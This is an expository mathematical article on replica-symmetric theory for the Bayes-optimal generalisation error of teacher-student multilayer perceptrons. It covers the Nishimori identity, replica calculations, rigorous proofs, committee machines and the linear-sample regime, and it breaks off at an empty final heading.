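# Replica-symmetric equations for the Bayes-optimal generalisation error of deep neural networks

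## The learning problem and the smallest possible error

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights using examples, which are inputs paired with outputs. The test error, or generalisation error, measures how far off the trained network is on inputs it was not trained on. The Bayes-optimal error is the lowest average test error that any learning procedure can reach, however long it runs, for a given source of data and number of examples. Nobody can compute it for photographs or sentences, because nobody knows the random process that generates them. When the rules of the process are known, the Bayes-optimal error is a definite number, and a natural choice of process is another neural network with random weights.

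Physicists have computed errors of this kind since the 1980s with tools from the theory of spin glasses, which are magnets whose atoms interact with random strengths. The calculation replaces the weights, which may number in the millions, with a few averages, called order parameters, that summarise what the network has learned. A small closed set of equations, the replica-symmetric equations, determines the order parameters and the error. For a long time this worked only for single neurons, networks with a handful of neurons, or networks simplified in some other way. Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, still described deep networks whose layers are all about as wide as the input as a major challenge for the field. In the same year Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2023), in *Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, conjectured a formula for such networks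 when the examples are about as numerous as the input coordinates. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, later studied the harder case in which the examples are about as numerous as the weights.

### Teacher and student

The network in question is the multi-layer perceptron, the plainest deep architecture. It takes an input x of d numbers and passes it through L hidden layers with k₁, k₂, …, k_L neurons. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed non-linear function σ, the activation. A last weighted sum produces a single number:

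F(x; θ) = (1/√k_L) vᵀ σ( … (1/√k₁) W⁽²⁾ σ( (1/√d) W⁽¹⁾ x ) … )

Here W⁽ˡ⁾ is the weight matrix of layer l, the entries of v are the readouts, and θ denotes all of these parameters. The square roots keep every sum at order one as the network grows. With one hidden layer of width k, the formula reduces to F(x; θ) = (1/√k) vᵀ σ(Wx/√d).

Now take two networks of this shape. The teacher has random weights θ⁰: its matrix entries are independent draws from a distribution P_W with mean zero and variance one, and its readouts are independent draws from a distribution P_v with unit second moment. Feed it n inputs whose coordinates are independent standard Gaussian numbers, and add Gaussian noise of variance Δ to each output:

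yᵢ = F(xᵢ; θ⁰) + √Δ zᵢ,  i = 1, …, n.

The n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) form the training set D. The student is a network of the same architecture that learns from D. It is also given the widths, the activation, the two weight distributions (the prior) and the noise level Δ, and lacks only θ⁰.

Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015), in *Statistical physics of inference*, trace the teacher-student setting to a problem that Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida posed in the late 1980s for the perceptron, a single artificial neuron. They explain that physicists like this setting because the connection between inference and statistical physics is clearest there, not because the Bayesian approach is more correct than others.

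One can object that no real data set comes from a random multi-layer perceptron. Barbier and colleagues answer that such networks can approximate very general functions and so form a broad class of targets. That is true of the architecture, but a network with independent random weights has rather little structure compared with others in the class. Cui and colleagues give what seems a better reply. They accept that their assumptions are far from practice, but find it hard to imagine a theory of deep learning that cannot answer even this case. The student here knows a great deal about the teacher, and a learner who knows less can do no better on average, so the result is a lower bound on any learner's average error.

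### Why no learner can do better

Everything the student can infer about the teacher sits in the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data. Bayes' rule gives it as

P(θ | D) = (1/Z(D)) · P(θ) · ∏ᵢ (2πΔ)^(−1/2) exp[ −(yᵢ − F(xᵢ; θ))² / (2Δ) ].

Weights that reproduce the labels to within the noise get a large share, weights that miss them get almost none, and Z(D) makes the total equal to one. Write ⟨·⟩ for an average over the posterior. For a new input x, the student's best prediction under square loss is the posterior mean m = ⟨F(x; θ)⟩, which is also the expected value of the new label y given x and D. The proof takes two lines. For any other prediction ŷ based on the same data,

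E[(y − ŷ)² | x, D] = E[(y − m)² | x, D] + (m − ŷ)²,

because the cross term averages to zero. The first term does not depend on ŷ, and the second is zero only at ŷ = m.

The argument doesn't depend on how ŷ was produced, so ŷ may come from gradient descent, a kernel method or a network with a different architecture. The bound holds on average over teachers, but it can fail for an individual teacher. For example, a procedure that always outputs one particular network's predictions would be unbeatable if the teacher happened to be that network, but would perform very badly otherwise.

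A small matter of convention causes confusion when numbers from different papers meet. Barbier and colleagues define the error against noisy test labels, so that it can never fall below Δ. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, measure it against the teacher's clean output, which removes the constant. In what follows ε is the clean version,

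ε = E[ (F(x; θ⁰) − ⟨F(x; θ)⟩)² ],

and the error on noisy labels is ε + Δ.

### The Nishimori identity and the factor of two

There are two ways to generate a teacher together with its data. One can draw θ⁰ from the prior and then produce the labels. Or one can draw the data set first, from its overall distribution, and afterwards draw θ⁰ from the posterior given that data set. Both recipes give the same joint distribution; that is all Bayes' rule asserts. But in the second recipe the teacher is simply one more sample from the posterior. If θ¹ and θ² are independent posterior samples, it follows that for any function f

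E[f(θ⁰, θ¹)] = E[f(θ², θ¹)].

This is the Nishimori identity, named after the physicist Hidetoshi Nishimori. It requires the student to have the correct prior and noise model, and as Zdeborová and Krzakala point out, it typically fails when either is wrong. It accounts for much of the simplicity of the Bayes-optimal theory, because a quantity that compares the student with the teacher equals one that compares two students.

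The first use is a relation between two kinds of error. Suppose the student does not average over the posterior but draws a single set of weights θ¹ from it and predicts with that. The resulting error is the Gibbs error. Let λ⁰, λ¹ and λ² be the outputs of the teacher and of two posterior samples on the same new input, and define

K_d = E[(λ⁰)²] and K = E[λ⁰λ¹].

By the Nishimori identity K_d is also the mean square of λ¹, and K is also E[λ¹λ²]. Expanding the square for the single sample gives

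E[(λ⁰ − λ¹)²] = K_d + K_d − 2K = 2(K_d − K).

For the posterior mean, the average of ⟨λ⟩² is E[λ¹λ²] = K, and so

ε = E[(λ⁰ − ⟨λ⟩)²] = K_d − 2K + K = K_d − K.

The error of one posterior sample is exactly twice that of the posterior mean. Given the training data, the teacher and the sample are independent draws from the posterior, so the mean square distance between their outputs is twice the mean square distance of either from the posterior mean. If the test labels are noisy, the factor of two holds only after subtracting the noise variance Δ from both errors.

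The relation saves a great deal of computation. Estimating a posterior mean takes many independent samples from a distribution over tens of thousands of weights, whereas estimating the Gibbs error takes one, and halving it gives ε. Barbier and colleagues use this method in their simulations. To check that it was valid, they ran two independent Monte Carlo chains on a network with one hidden layer (d = 150, k = 75, n = 5d²) and compared the distance between the two chains' outputs with the distance from one chain's outputs to the teacher's. After enough steps the distances agreed, even when the chains started from random weights and had settled in a state worse than the optimal one, where the derivation above does not guarantee agreement. In a glassy regime where the chains never settle, the identity failed, so halving the Gibbs error would have given the wrong ε.

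### Free entropy

The formula ε = K_d − K leaves the real work undone, since K depends on the posterior. One could try to sample it, but the posterior lives in a space whose dimension grows like d², and Cui and colleagues call the sampling a difficult task. The physicists' route goes through the normalising constant instead. The free entropy is its average logarithm per training sample:

f = (1/n) E[ln Z(D)].

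Gabrié and colleagues use the name free energy for the same object, up to normalisation. It has a direct meaning in information theory. Z(D) is the probability density of the observed labels, given the inputs, for a teacher drawn from the prior. Hence −nf is the entropy of the labels: how unpredictable they are to someone who has seen only the inputs. Part of that unpredictability is mere noise, which contributes ½ ln(2πeΔ) per label and remains even for someone who knows the teacher. The rest is the mutual information I between the teacher's weights and the data, the amount by which the data reduce uncertainty about the weights:

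I(θ⁰; D)/n = −f − ½ ln(2πeΔ).

Knowing f as a function of n is enough to find the error ε, because the growth of I with n determines the whole error curve. The theory assumes that, for large networks, the posterior's predictions for a new input follow a Gaussian distribution. Their variance is then ε, and one more label adds ½ ln(1 + ε/Δ) nats (natural units of information) about the teacher. At Δ = 0.1, this is 0.97 nats when ε is 0.6 and 0.35 nats when ε has fallen to 0.1. The label adds less as ε falls because the student can already predict it more accurately. The remaining step is to average a logarithm over all teachers and data sets, which the replica method does using averages of powers of Z.

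### Weights against samples

The equations describe the limit d → ∞, and their form depends on how fast the widths and the number of samples grow with d. Nguyen and Barbier run simulations of networks with one hidden layer at d = 200 and k = 100. Such a network has 100 × 200 = 20,000 inner weights and 100 readouts, for a total of 20,100 parameters.

| Regime | How the sizes grow | Example with d = 200 | Parameters per sample |
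|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite width | k far larger than n and d | k = 100,000, n = 400 | about 50,000 |
| Linear-sample | k and n in proportion to d | k = 100, n = 400 (α₁ = n/d = 2) | about 50 |
| Quadratic-sample | k in proportion to d, n to d² | k = 100, n = 20,000 (α = n/d² = 0.5) | about 1 |

At infinite width the inner weights hardly need to move for the network to fit its data. Learning reduces to kernel regression: the network computes a fixed, very long list of features of the input, and the data decide only how to combine them. The features owe nothing to the task. (Barbier and colleagues note an exception, in which very small readouts bring task-dependent features back even at infinite width.)

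The linear-sample regime, often called the proportional regime, keeps the width ratios γ_l = k_l/d fixed. The network is no longer infinitely wide compared with its input, but it still has many more parameters than there are samples. Cui and colleagues conclude that the best possible student then learns only a linear function of the input, however deep the teacher is.

Once the number of samples grows quadratically, the data can in principle determine the weights. Barbier and colleagues call this the interpolation regime and count its analysis among the field's long-open problems. They also note that large language models are in a roughly similar position, because their parameters and training tokens grow in equal proportion. The comparison applies only to this ratio, since language models are not multi-layer perceptrons with Gaussian inputs.

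A regime specifies how d, k and n scale relative to one another, so a single network of fixed size does not belong to any particular regime. The case d = 200, k = 100 and n = 4,000 can be described equally well by α₁ = 20 or α = 0.1, and only a comparison with simulation can show which limit is the better approximation.

### Hermite coefficients

The activation decides how much of the teacher is easy to learn. With Gaussian inputs and many of them, the weighted sum that enters a first-layer neuron is a standard Gaussian number z, and for such a z every reasonable activation splits into uncorrelated pieces:

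σ(z) = μ₀ + μ₁ z + (μ₂/2)(z² − 1) + (μ₃/6)(z³ − 3z) + …

The polynomials are the Hermite polynomials He_m(z), and the Hermite coefficients are μ_m = E[σ(z) He_m(z)]. Because the pieces are uncorrelated, their mean squares add: E[σ(z)²] = μ₀² + μ₁² + μ₂²/2 + μ₃²/6 + …. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), has a constant and a quadratic part, while an odd function such as the hyperbolic tangent has neither. The coefficients below are from Barbier and colleagues, and the shares of the variance (excluding the constant part) follow from them.

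| Activation | μ₀ | μ₁ | μ₂ | μ₃ | Linear share | Quadratic share | Higher orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(2z) | 0 | 0.729 | 0 | −0.614 | 84% | 0% | 16% |
| ReLU(z) | 0.399 | 0.5 | 0.399 | 0 | 73% | 23% | 3% |

Inserting the expansion into a network with one hidden layer turns the whole function into a sum of the same kind (for an activation with μ₀ = 0):

F(x; θ) = (μ₁/√d) (vᵀW/√k) x + (μ₂/2d) Tr[ (Wᵀ diag(v) W/√k)(xxᵀ − I) ] + …

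The linear term depends on the weights only through the vector vᵀW, which has d = 200 entries, and a few hundred samples can constrain them considerably. The quadratic term depends on a symmetric 200 × 200 matrix with 20,100 distinct entries, and making progress in learning it takes on the order of d² samples. The cubic term involves a symmetric array with 1,353,400 distinct entries. Twenty thousand samples cannot determine these entries individually, although all of them are built from the same 20,100 weights. The cubic and higher terms therefore act like extra noise on the labels until the student begins to recover individual teacher neurons, a change known as specialisation.

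For tanh(2z), the teacher's output has variance K_d = 0.635, of which the linear part contributes μ₁² = 0.532. As a first estimate, a Bayes-optimal student that has learned the linear part perfectly and nothing else has K = 0.532 and error ε = 0.103, while a single posterior sample has an error of 0.206. With ReLU and readouts that average to zero, a student that had learned both the linear and quadratic parts would have an error of only 0.011. Whether μ₂ vanishes thus changes the problem a good deal, and it also determines which version of the theory applies. Nguyen and Barbier require μ₂ = 0, while Barbier and colleagues treat both cases for one hidden layer.

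### A theory of the end state

Zdeborová and Krzakala distinguish between whether the data in an inference problem contain enough information to recover the hidden variables and whether an algorithm can extract that information in reasonable time. The Bayes-optimal error concerns the first question, since it is the lowest error achievable with n samples. The order parameters show which parts of the teacher a student with that error has recovered.

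Barbier and colleagues make no theoretical claim about what happens during training; they assume the student has finished learning, with as much computing time as it needed. The posterior also does not describe what gradient descent finds, since practical algorithms, as Gabrié and colleagues stress, do not sample the possible solutions evenly and seem to prefer those that generalise well. Even with that preference, their error averaged over teachers cannot fall below ε. It can easily stay above ε, and the equations alone do not determine for how long.

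## How the replica-symmetric calculation works

The average of ln Z(D) seldom has a closed form, but the averages of Z(D)², Z(D)³ and other whole-number powers are much easier to compute. The replica method uses these averages to obtain the average of ln Z(D), although there is no general proof that the method is valid.

The simplest network for this calculation has no hidden layer, and its output is F(x; w) = wᵀx/√d. The teacher's d weights w⁰ are independent standard Gaussians, and the n = α₁d labels are yᵢ = w⁰ᵀxᵢ/√d + √Δ zᵢ. This is linear regression, which statisticians can solve without replicas, so the result can be checked. The steps below follow the order in *Four lectures on Statistical Physics of Learning* (Loureiro, 2024), which carries them out for a more general model.

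### From a logarithm to replicas

For small s, Zˢ = exp(s ln Z) ≈ 1 + s ln Z, and therefore

E[ln Z] = lim_{s→0} (1/s) ln E[Zˢ].

The replica trick is to compute E[Zˢ] for s = 1, 2, 3, …, find a formula in which s can be any real number, and then let s go to zero. When s is a whole number, Zˢ is a product of s copies of the same integral, each over its own weight vector w¹, …, wˢ. These copies are called replicas, and they represent s students with the same training set.

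Averaging over the labels brings in the teacher. Given the inputs X, the labels have probability density Z(D), so the average multiplies Zˢ by one more factor of Z:

E[Zˢ] = E_X ∫ dy₁ … dyₙ Z(D)ˢ⁺¹.

All s + 1 weight vectors, including the teacher, now enter the formula in the same way. This symmetry is another form of the Nishimori identity. If the student had the wrong prior or noise level, the teacher's factor would differ from the other s.

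### The average over the data

Hold the s + 1 weight vectors fixed and draw an input x. The outputs λᵃ = wᵃ·x/√d, with a = 0, 1, …, s, are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariance

Q_ab = E[λᵃλᵇ] = (1/d) Σⱼ wⱼᵃ wⱼᵇ.

Q is the overlap matrix. The weight vectors have d entries each, but the average over x depends on them only through Q. The samples are independent, so each contributes the same factor,

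G(Q) = ∫ dy E_λ ∏ₐ (2πΔ)^(−1/2) exp[ −(y − λᵃ)² / (2Δ) ],

and E[Zˢ] is the average of G(Q)ⁿ over weight vectors drawn from the prior. There is a price, as Loureiro points out. For a given data set the replicas were independent, and the average over data sets has coupled them through Q.

### Energy, entropy and the saddle point

Now sort the weight vectors by their overlap matrix. If V(Q) is the probability density with which s + 1 draws from the prior have overlaps Q, then

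E[Zˢ] = ∫ dQ V(Q) G(Q)ⁿ.

Physicists call G the energy term and V the entropy term. G is large when the replicas' labels agree, which favours large overlaps. Almost all pairs of random vectors are nearly orthogonal, so V is largest when the replicas are too.

Finding V(Q) means integrating over all weights under the constraint that their overlaps equal Q. The standard device is to write the constraint as an integral over a second matrix Q̂, whose entries are the conjugate order parameters. They work like Lagrange multipliers: Q̂ tilts the prior until weights with overlaps Q become typical. The constraint is then a sum over the d coordinates in an exponent, so the integral splits into d identical ones, each over a single coordinate of the s + 1 vectors:

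V(Q) ≈ exp{ d · extr_Q̂ [ −½ Tr(QQ̂) + ln E exp(½ Σ_ab Q̂_ab wᵃwᵇ) ] }.

Here "extr" means the value at the stationary point, and each wᵃ is now one number from the prior. For Gaussian weights the stationary point is Q̂ = I − Q⁻¹, and

V(Q) ≈ exp{ (d/2) [ ln det Q − Tr Q + s + 1 ] }.

Both terms are exponentials of d times something of order one. As d grows, the largest value of the integrand dominates the integral, and one may replace the integral by that value. This is the saddle-point method:

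(1/d) ln E[Zˢ] → max_Q { ½ [ ln det Q − Tr Q + s + 1 ] + α₁ ln G(Q) }.

### The replica-symmetric form and the limit of zero replicas

The maximum is over matrices Q with s + 1 rows, but s has to go to zero. Treating s as a real number requires a guess at the form of the best Q. The simplest guess is the replica-symmetric ansatz, which sets Q_aa = 1 for every replica and Q_ab = q for every pair. The diagonal entries are 1 because the teacher's weights have unit variance and the students are statistically indistinguishable from the teacher.

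Such a matrix has the eigenvalue 1 − q, repeated s times, and the eigenvalue 1 + sq once. That gives

ln det Q = s ln(1 − q) + ln(1 + sq),

ln G(Q) = −(s/2) ln[2π(Δ + 1 − q)] − ½ ln(s + 1).

Nothing now requires s to be whole. Expanding to first order in s and dividing by s leaves

Φ(q) = ½ [ q + ln(1 − q) ] − (α₁/2) ln[ 2πe(Δ + 1 − q) ].

Φ is the free entropy per weight, so f = Φ/α₁ at the maximum. The last term is minus the entropy of α₁ Gaussian numbers of variance Δ + 1 − q, which is the student's uncertainty about a new noisy label. Setting the derivative to zero gives

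q/(1 − q) = α₁/(Δ + 1 − q).

For this network the teacher's output has variance K_d = 1, and the outputs of teacher and student have covariance K = q, so the Bayes-optimal error is ε = 1 − q. Substituting,

ε = (Δ + ε)/(Δ + ε + α₁), or ε² + (α₁ + Δ − 1)ε − Δ = 0.

The product of the two roots is −Δ, so exactly one of them is positive:

ε = ½ [ 1 − Δ − α₁ + √((1 − Δ − α₁)² + 4Δ) ].

The table below gives the solutions at Δ = 0.1. The parameter r = α₁/(Δ + ε) is the off-diagonal entry of Q̂ in the limit s → 0, and the last column is ½ ln(1 + ε/Δ).

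| α₁ | Overlap q | Error ε | Conjugate parameter r | Nats gained from one more label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.426 | 0.574 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.730 | 0.270 | 2.70 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.916 | 0.084 | 10.84 | 0.31 |

In terms of the conjugate parameter r, the equation is ε = 1/(1 + r). This is the error in estimating one standard Gaussian number w from the single observation √r·w plus standard Gaussian noise. The calculation reduces the regression problem, in which every label mixes all d weights, to d separate problems with one weight each. More data or less noise in the labels raises r, which makes each observation clearer.

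The result passes two checks. Without noise, ε falls linearly from 1 to zero at α₁ = 1 and stays there, as expected, because n exact linear equations fix n of the d directions in weight space. For Δ > 0, ε can also be computed without replicas. The posterior is exactly Gaussian with covariance (I + XᵀX/(dΔ))⁻¹, where the rows of X are the inputs, and ε is the average diagonal entry of that matrix. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a theorem about the eigenvalues of large random matrices, then gives the same quadratic equation.

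### Which steps lack a proof

Most of the manipulations can be made rigorous with some extra work, but Loureiro names two that in general cannot. The calculation takes the limit d → ∞ before s → 0, although the free entropy is defined with the limits in the opposite order. It also computes E[Zˢ] only for integer s and then uses the formula near s = 0, although different functions can agree at every integer and differ in between. Replica symmetry is a further assumption, and it can be false even when the other two steps are valid.

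### Why one overlap is enough in Bayes-optimal learning

The replica-symmetric ansatz is that any two posterior samples have the same overlap q, up to fluctuations that vanish as d grows, and that each sample also has overlap q with the teacher.

The Nishimori identity guarantees that the two kinds of overlap agree on average, but the overlap could still be 0.2 for half of all pairs and 0.8 for the other half. Ruling this out requires overlap concentration, which is proved roughly as follows. The student receives a weak extra observation of every weight, √η·wⱼ⁰ plus standard Gaussian noise. The first derivative of the free entropy per weight with respect to η is half the average overlap. The second derivative is proportional to d times a measure of how much the overlap varies between posterior samples. Because the average overlap stays between 0 and 1, its derivative cannot be of order d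 over a whole interval of η, so the variation must be small for nearly every η. A separate argument bounds how much the overlap differs between data sets, and the extra observation can be so weak that it leaves the limiting free entropy unchanged.

The hint matters, for example, when the labels depend only on |w·x|. In that case w and −w fit equally well. Without the hint, the overlap is +q or −q with equal probability, but even an arbitrarily faint hint selects one sign.

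### Mismatched students

If the regression student assumes a noise variance of 1 when the true value is 0.1, the replica calculation needs separate unknowns for the overlap with the teacher and the overlap between students. At α₁ = 1, these are 0.382 and 0.228. The posterior mean has error 0.464, compared with the optimal 0.270. A single posterior sample has error 1.08, which is worse than always predicting zero and 2.3 times the error of the posterior mean. In the Bayes-optimal case, this ratio is 2.

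Replica symmetry still holds in this example, because the logarithm of the posterior is concave in the weights and so has a single peak. Loureiro gives this as the other broad class of problems, besides Bayes-optimal ones, in which one can prove replica symmetry. Neither proof covers a mismatched student whose posterior has many peaks. The posterior may then break up into separate clusters, with a large overlap between two samples from the same cluster and a small overlap between samples from different clusters. No single q describes such a posterior, so physicists use a more elaborate scheme called replica symmetry breaking. For John Hopfield's 1982 model of associative memory, however, Gabrié and colleagues report that this scheme only slightly refines the replica-symmetric estimates.

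Losing the Nishimori identity also makes proofs harder. Camilli, Contucci and colleagues (*Variational Bounds for Perceptron Learning from Structured Data*, 2026) studied a single neuron that learns to separate two Gaussian clouds of points, with a model that does not match how the data arose. They used concavity in place of the identity to derive upper and lower bounds on the free entropy, which differ only in the order of two optimisations. The bounds agree numerically in several common settings, but there is no general proof that they are equal.

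### The proof for a single layer

For Bayes-optimal learning without hidden layers, the replica formula is a theorem. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal errors and phase transitions in high-dimensional generalized linear models*, proved it for labels of the form y = φ(w⁰·x/√d), where φ is almost any function and may include randomness. In the notation used here, with weights of unit variance, the free entropy per weight converges to

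max_q min_r { ψ(r) + α₁Ψ(q) − rq/2 }.

Each of the two functions is the free entropy of a problem with a single unknown number. In ψ(r) the unknown is one weight, which the student sees through Gaussian noise at signal strength r. In Ψ(q) it is the part of one label's weighted sum that the student cannot yet predict. For linear regression, minimising over r gives back Φ(q). The stationary points satisfy

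q = 2ψ′(r), r = 2α₁Ψ′(q),

which are the saddle-point equations in general form. The overlap also determines the error. For a deterministic φ with Hermite coefficients μ_m, the covariance between the outputs of teacher and student is K = Σ_m μ_m² qᵐ/m!, and ε = K_d − K.

In the fuller version of the paper, Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) list the conditions:

- The prior has a finite third moment and allows at least two values.
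- The inputs have independent entries with mean zero, variance one and bounded third moments. They need not be Gaussian.
- The output function is continuous almost everywhere, and its outputs have a bounded moment of some order above two.
- The labels carry some Gaussian noise, however little, or take whole-number values only.

The regression example meets all of these conditions. A problem whose inputs have correlated entries does not. Neither does one where the student has the wrong prior, since the proof relies on the Nishimori identity throughout.

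Adaptive interpolation connects the real learning problem, at t = 0, to a collection of one-number problems, at t = 1, through a continuous family of problems, without using replicas. The free entropy is easy to compute at t = 1. Its rate of change in t contains one difficult term, with the factor Q − q(t), where Q is the actual overlap between student and teacher and q(t) is a function we can choose. If q(t) is the average overlap at stage t, this term vanishes in the limit because the overlap concentrates around its average. The variance of the overlap, averaged over small hints, shrinks at least as fast as d^(−1/8). Two choices of path then give matching lower and upper bounds on the free entropy at t = 0.

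The formula for the error holds whenever the best q is unique, which is the case for almost every α₁.

### When the equations have several solutions

The equations have one solution for linear regression but can have several for other problems. Each solution describes a region of weight space, and its free entropy measures how much posterior probability the region holds. If the free entropies per weight of two solutions differ by 0.01, their probabilities differ by a factor of e^(0.01d), which is about 22,000 at d = 1,000 and about 10⁴³ at d = 10,000. In the limit of large d, the solution with the highest free entropy holds all the posterior probability, and the theorem confirms that it alone gives the Bayes-optimal error.

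The other solutions matter for algorithms. The equations are usually solved by iterating from a starting value. For the regression problem at α₁ = 1, starting from ε = 1, this produces 0.524, 0.384, 0.326 and so on down to 0.270. In the limit of large d, the value after each iteration is also the error, after the same number of steps, of approximate message passing, a learning algorithm that repeatedly updates an estimate and an uncertainty for every weight. An algorithm that starts with no information about the weights stops at the first local maximum of the free entropy it reaches, even if there is a higher one further on.

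Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues do this calculation for a perceptron whose weights are each +1 or −1 and whose label is the sign of the weighted sum. Below α₁ ≈ 1.249, the best solution is imperfect. Above it, perfect recovery of the teacher has the highest free entropy, so a student with unlimited computing time would make no errors. But the imperfect solution remains metastable until α₁ ≈ 1.493, and message passing gets stuck in it. With d = 1,000 weights, roughly 1,250 examples contain enough information for perfect recovery, but the algorithm needs nearly 1,500. Physicists had computed both thresholds decades earlier but had not connected the larger one to algorithms.

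The gap is wider if the label records only whether the absolute value of the weighted sum exceeds 0.6745, a threshold that makes both labels equally common. Perfect recovery then becomes possible at α₁ = 1, but message passing needs α₁ ≈ 1.566. No rule with yes-or-no labels could allow perfect recovery at a lower α₁ than 1, since d binary weights hold d bits and each label supplies at most one. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm that succeeds in such gaps and tended to conjecture that none exists. Running a sampler for longer does not solve the problem either. In Loureiro's example of a simple magnet, the time to leave a metastable state grows exponentially with the number of atoms.

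### A narrow hidden layer

Adding a hidden layer of k neurons, with k fixed while d grows, changes less than one might expect. Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018), in *The committee machine*, treated networks whose output weights are fixed and known, mainly the one in their title, where each hidden neuron votes +1 or −1 and the majority decides the label. An input now reaches the output through k weighted sums, so the overlap between teacher and student is a k × k matrix:

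q_ll′ = (1/d) Σⱼ W⁰_lj W_l′j.

The entry q_ll′ measures how well student neuron l′ aligns with teacher neuron l. The conjugate parameter r also becomes a k × k matrix. The potential still has the form ψ(r) + α₁Ψ(q) − ½ Tr(rq), but ψ and Ψ now involve k-dimensional integrals. Aubin and colleagues proved the formula by adaptive interpolation, assuming without proof that a certain sum of derivatives is never negative.

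The matrix q can represent specialisation, in which each student neuron learns one teacher neuron. Swapping two hidden neurons does not change the committee's output, so the equations always have a solution in which all entries of q are equal and every student neuron has learned the same blend of teacher neurons. For k = 2 and Gaussian weights, this is the best solution up to α₁ ≈ 2.04. Beyond that point, the diagonal entries separate smoothly from the others, the student neurons specialise, and the error falls quickly. Message passing at d = 10,000 agreed closely with the predicted curve. The transition does not occur with linear activations.

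For many neurons, still with k far smaller than d, specialisation is abrupt as the number of samples per weight, α₁/k, increases. The specialised solution first appears at about 7.17 samples per weight, and its free entropy becomes the highest at about 7.65. The optimal error then drops from a plateau near 0.28 (guessing gives 0.5) and goes on to fall roughly as 1.25k/α₁. Message passing does not achieve this drop, because the unspecialised solution remains stable. According to the analysis of Aubin and colleagues, the algorithm does not reach the optimum until α₁ is at least of order k², or on the order of k samples per weight.

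### Where the k × k description breaks down

For k = 2 and d = 10,000, the overlap matrix replaces 20,000 weights with four numbers, but for k = 100 and d = 200 it replaces the same number of weights with 10,000 numbers. Doubling both k and d quadruples the number of weights and the number of overlaps, so the ratio of overlaps to weights stays at k/d and the larger network is no easier to describe.

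The saddle-point step also fails when k grows in proportion to d. This step replaces an integral by the largest value of its integrand, which neglects a correction for each variable of integration. With only a few variables, the corrections are negligible compared with an exponent of order d. But when k is proportional to d, the number of variables is of order d², the same order as the number of weights, and the corrections can be as large as the exponent.

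When k is far smaller than d, it is harmless to keep only two numbers, a common value for the diagonal of q and another for the rest, as Aubin and colleagues did for large k. Two unrelated neurons have a chance overlap of about 1/√d, and there are too few pairs for these overlaps to add up. They do add up when k is comparable to d. At k = 100 and d = 200, the 9,900 off-diagonal entries have a mean square of 1/200, so their squares sum to about 50, while the diagonal of a perfectly specialised student contributes 100. The small overlaps are together comparable in importance to specialisation, so a theory of wide layers needs order parameters that capture their joint effect. In 2018 Aubin and colleagues called the case of k comparable to d challenging even for the non-rigorous replica method.

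## Linearly many samples: a deep network is learned as a linear model

When n grows only in proportion to d, the student has far too little data to tell the teacher's hidden neurons apart. It can still learn one vector of d numbers, and a single overlap measures how well it has learned that vector. Cui and colleagues reached this conclusion for any number of hidden layers, using the replica method and three conjectures. Camilli, Tieplova and colleagues (2025), in *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models*, later proved the regression formula for smooth activations.

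The vector comes from replacing each activation by a straight line. If the line in layer l has slope κ₁⁽ˡ⁾, a teacher with two hidden layers turns into

κ₁⁽¹⁾κ₁⁽²⁾ · vᵀW⁽²⁾W⁽¹⁾x / √(k₂k₁d).

As with one hidden layer, the linear function depends on the weights only through a vector of d numbers, here vᵀW⁽²⁾W⁽¹⁾. With d = 500 and two hidden layers of 700 neurons, the network has 840,700 weights, but learning the linear function requires learning only the 500 entries of this vector.

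### Three conjectures

In the single-layer calculation, the outputs of the replicas on a new input were jointly Gaussian because each was a weighted sum of Gaussian numbers. This is not guaranteed for a network with hidden layers, so Cui and colleagues conjecture that, in the limit of large d, the outputs of a few posterior samples are jointly Gaussian when their weights are fixed and the input varies. For one hidden layer with independent random weights, mathematicians had already proved that the output is Gaussian. Posterior weights depend on the data, but by the Nishimori identity a posterior sample has, on average over data sets, the same distribution as the teacher's weights. Cui and colleagues use this to extend the Gaussian property to the posterior. For deeper networks they had no such theorem, even for random weights.

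A separate conjecture gives the covariances. Let Ω_l^{ab} be the matrix of covariances between the layer-l neurons of posterior sample a and those of sample b. Then

Ω_l^{ab} = (κ₁⁽ˡ⁾)² · W_l^a Ω_{l−1}^{ab} (W_l^b)ᵀ / k_{l−1} + δ_ab (κ*⁽ˡ⁾)² I, with Ω₀ = I.

Here δ_ab is 1 if a and b are the same sample and 0 otherwise, and κ* measures how far the activation departs from a straight line. In the first layer, for example, two different neurons receive weighted sums with a small correlation c, typically about 1/√d. For an odd activation, the covariance of their outputs is μ₁²c + μ₃²c³/6 + …. At d = 500, c is about 0.045 and c³ about 0.00009, so only the linear term matters. When a neuron is paired with itself, c = 1 and every term contributes, which produces the extra multiple of the identity matrix.

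Repeating the argument in the next layer requires treating the first layer's outputs as Gaussian. Cui and colleagues call this a strong assumption and support it with earlier work in which the higher cumulants, which measure departures from a Gaussian, shrink as the layers widen.

The factor δ_ab relies on the remaining conjecture, that there is no specialisation. If a student neuron matched a teacher neuron, the two would share their non-linear parts as well, and the extra term would also appear for a ≠ b. Cui and colleagues conjecture that the largest overlap between a student and a teacher neuron is only of order 1/√d, the size of a chance overlap. Their evidence comes from the committee machine, where specialisation requires α₁ to be at least of order k. Here α₁ stays fixed while k grows, so it should be far below that threshold. This is an extrapolation, because the committee-machine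 analysis assumed that k is much smaller than d.

It may seem odd that a student can learn anything when none of its neurons resembles any of the teacher's. With one hidden layer, the linear part of the covariance K between the outputs of teacher and student is

μ₁² · (1/k) Σ_ij v⁰_i v_j q_ij,

where q_ij is the overlap between teacher neuron i and student neuron j. Suppose that q_ij = q·v⁰_i v_j/k. The sum then gives μ₁²q, although a typical overlap is only about 1/k, or 0.0014 at k = 700. That is far below the chance level of 0.045 at d = 500, but there are 490,000 pairs and each contribution has the same sign. The cubic term uses the cubes of the overlaps, and its corresponding sum is only about 9q³/k², or 0.00002 for q = 1. The student can therefore learn the linear part completely while learning nothing of the cubic part.

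### The recursion and the equivalent linear model

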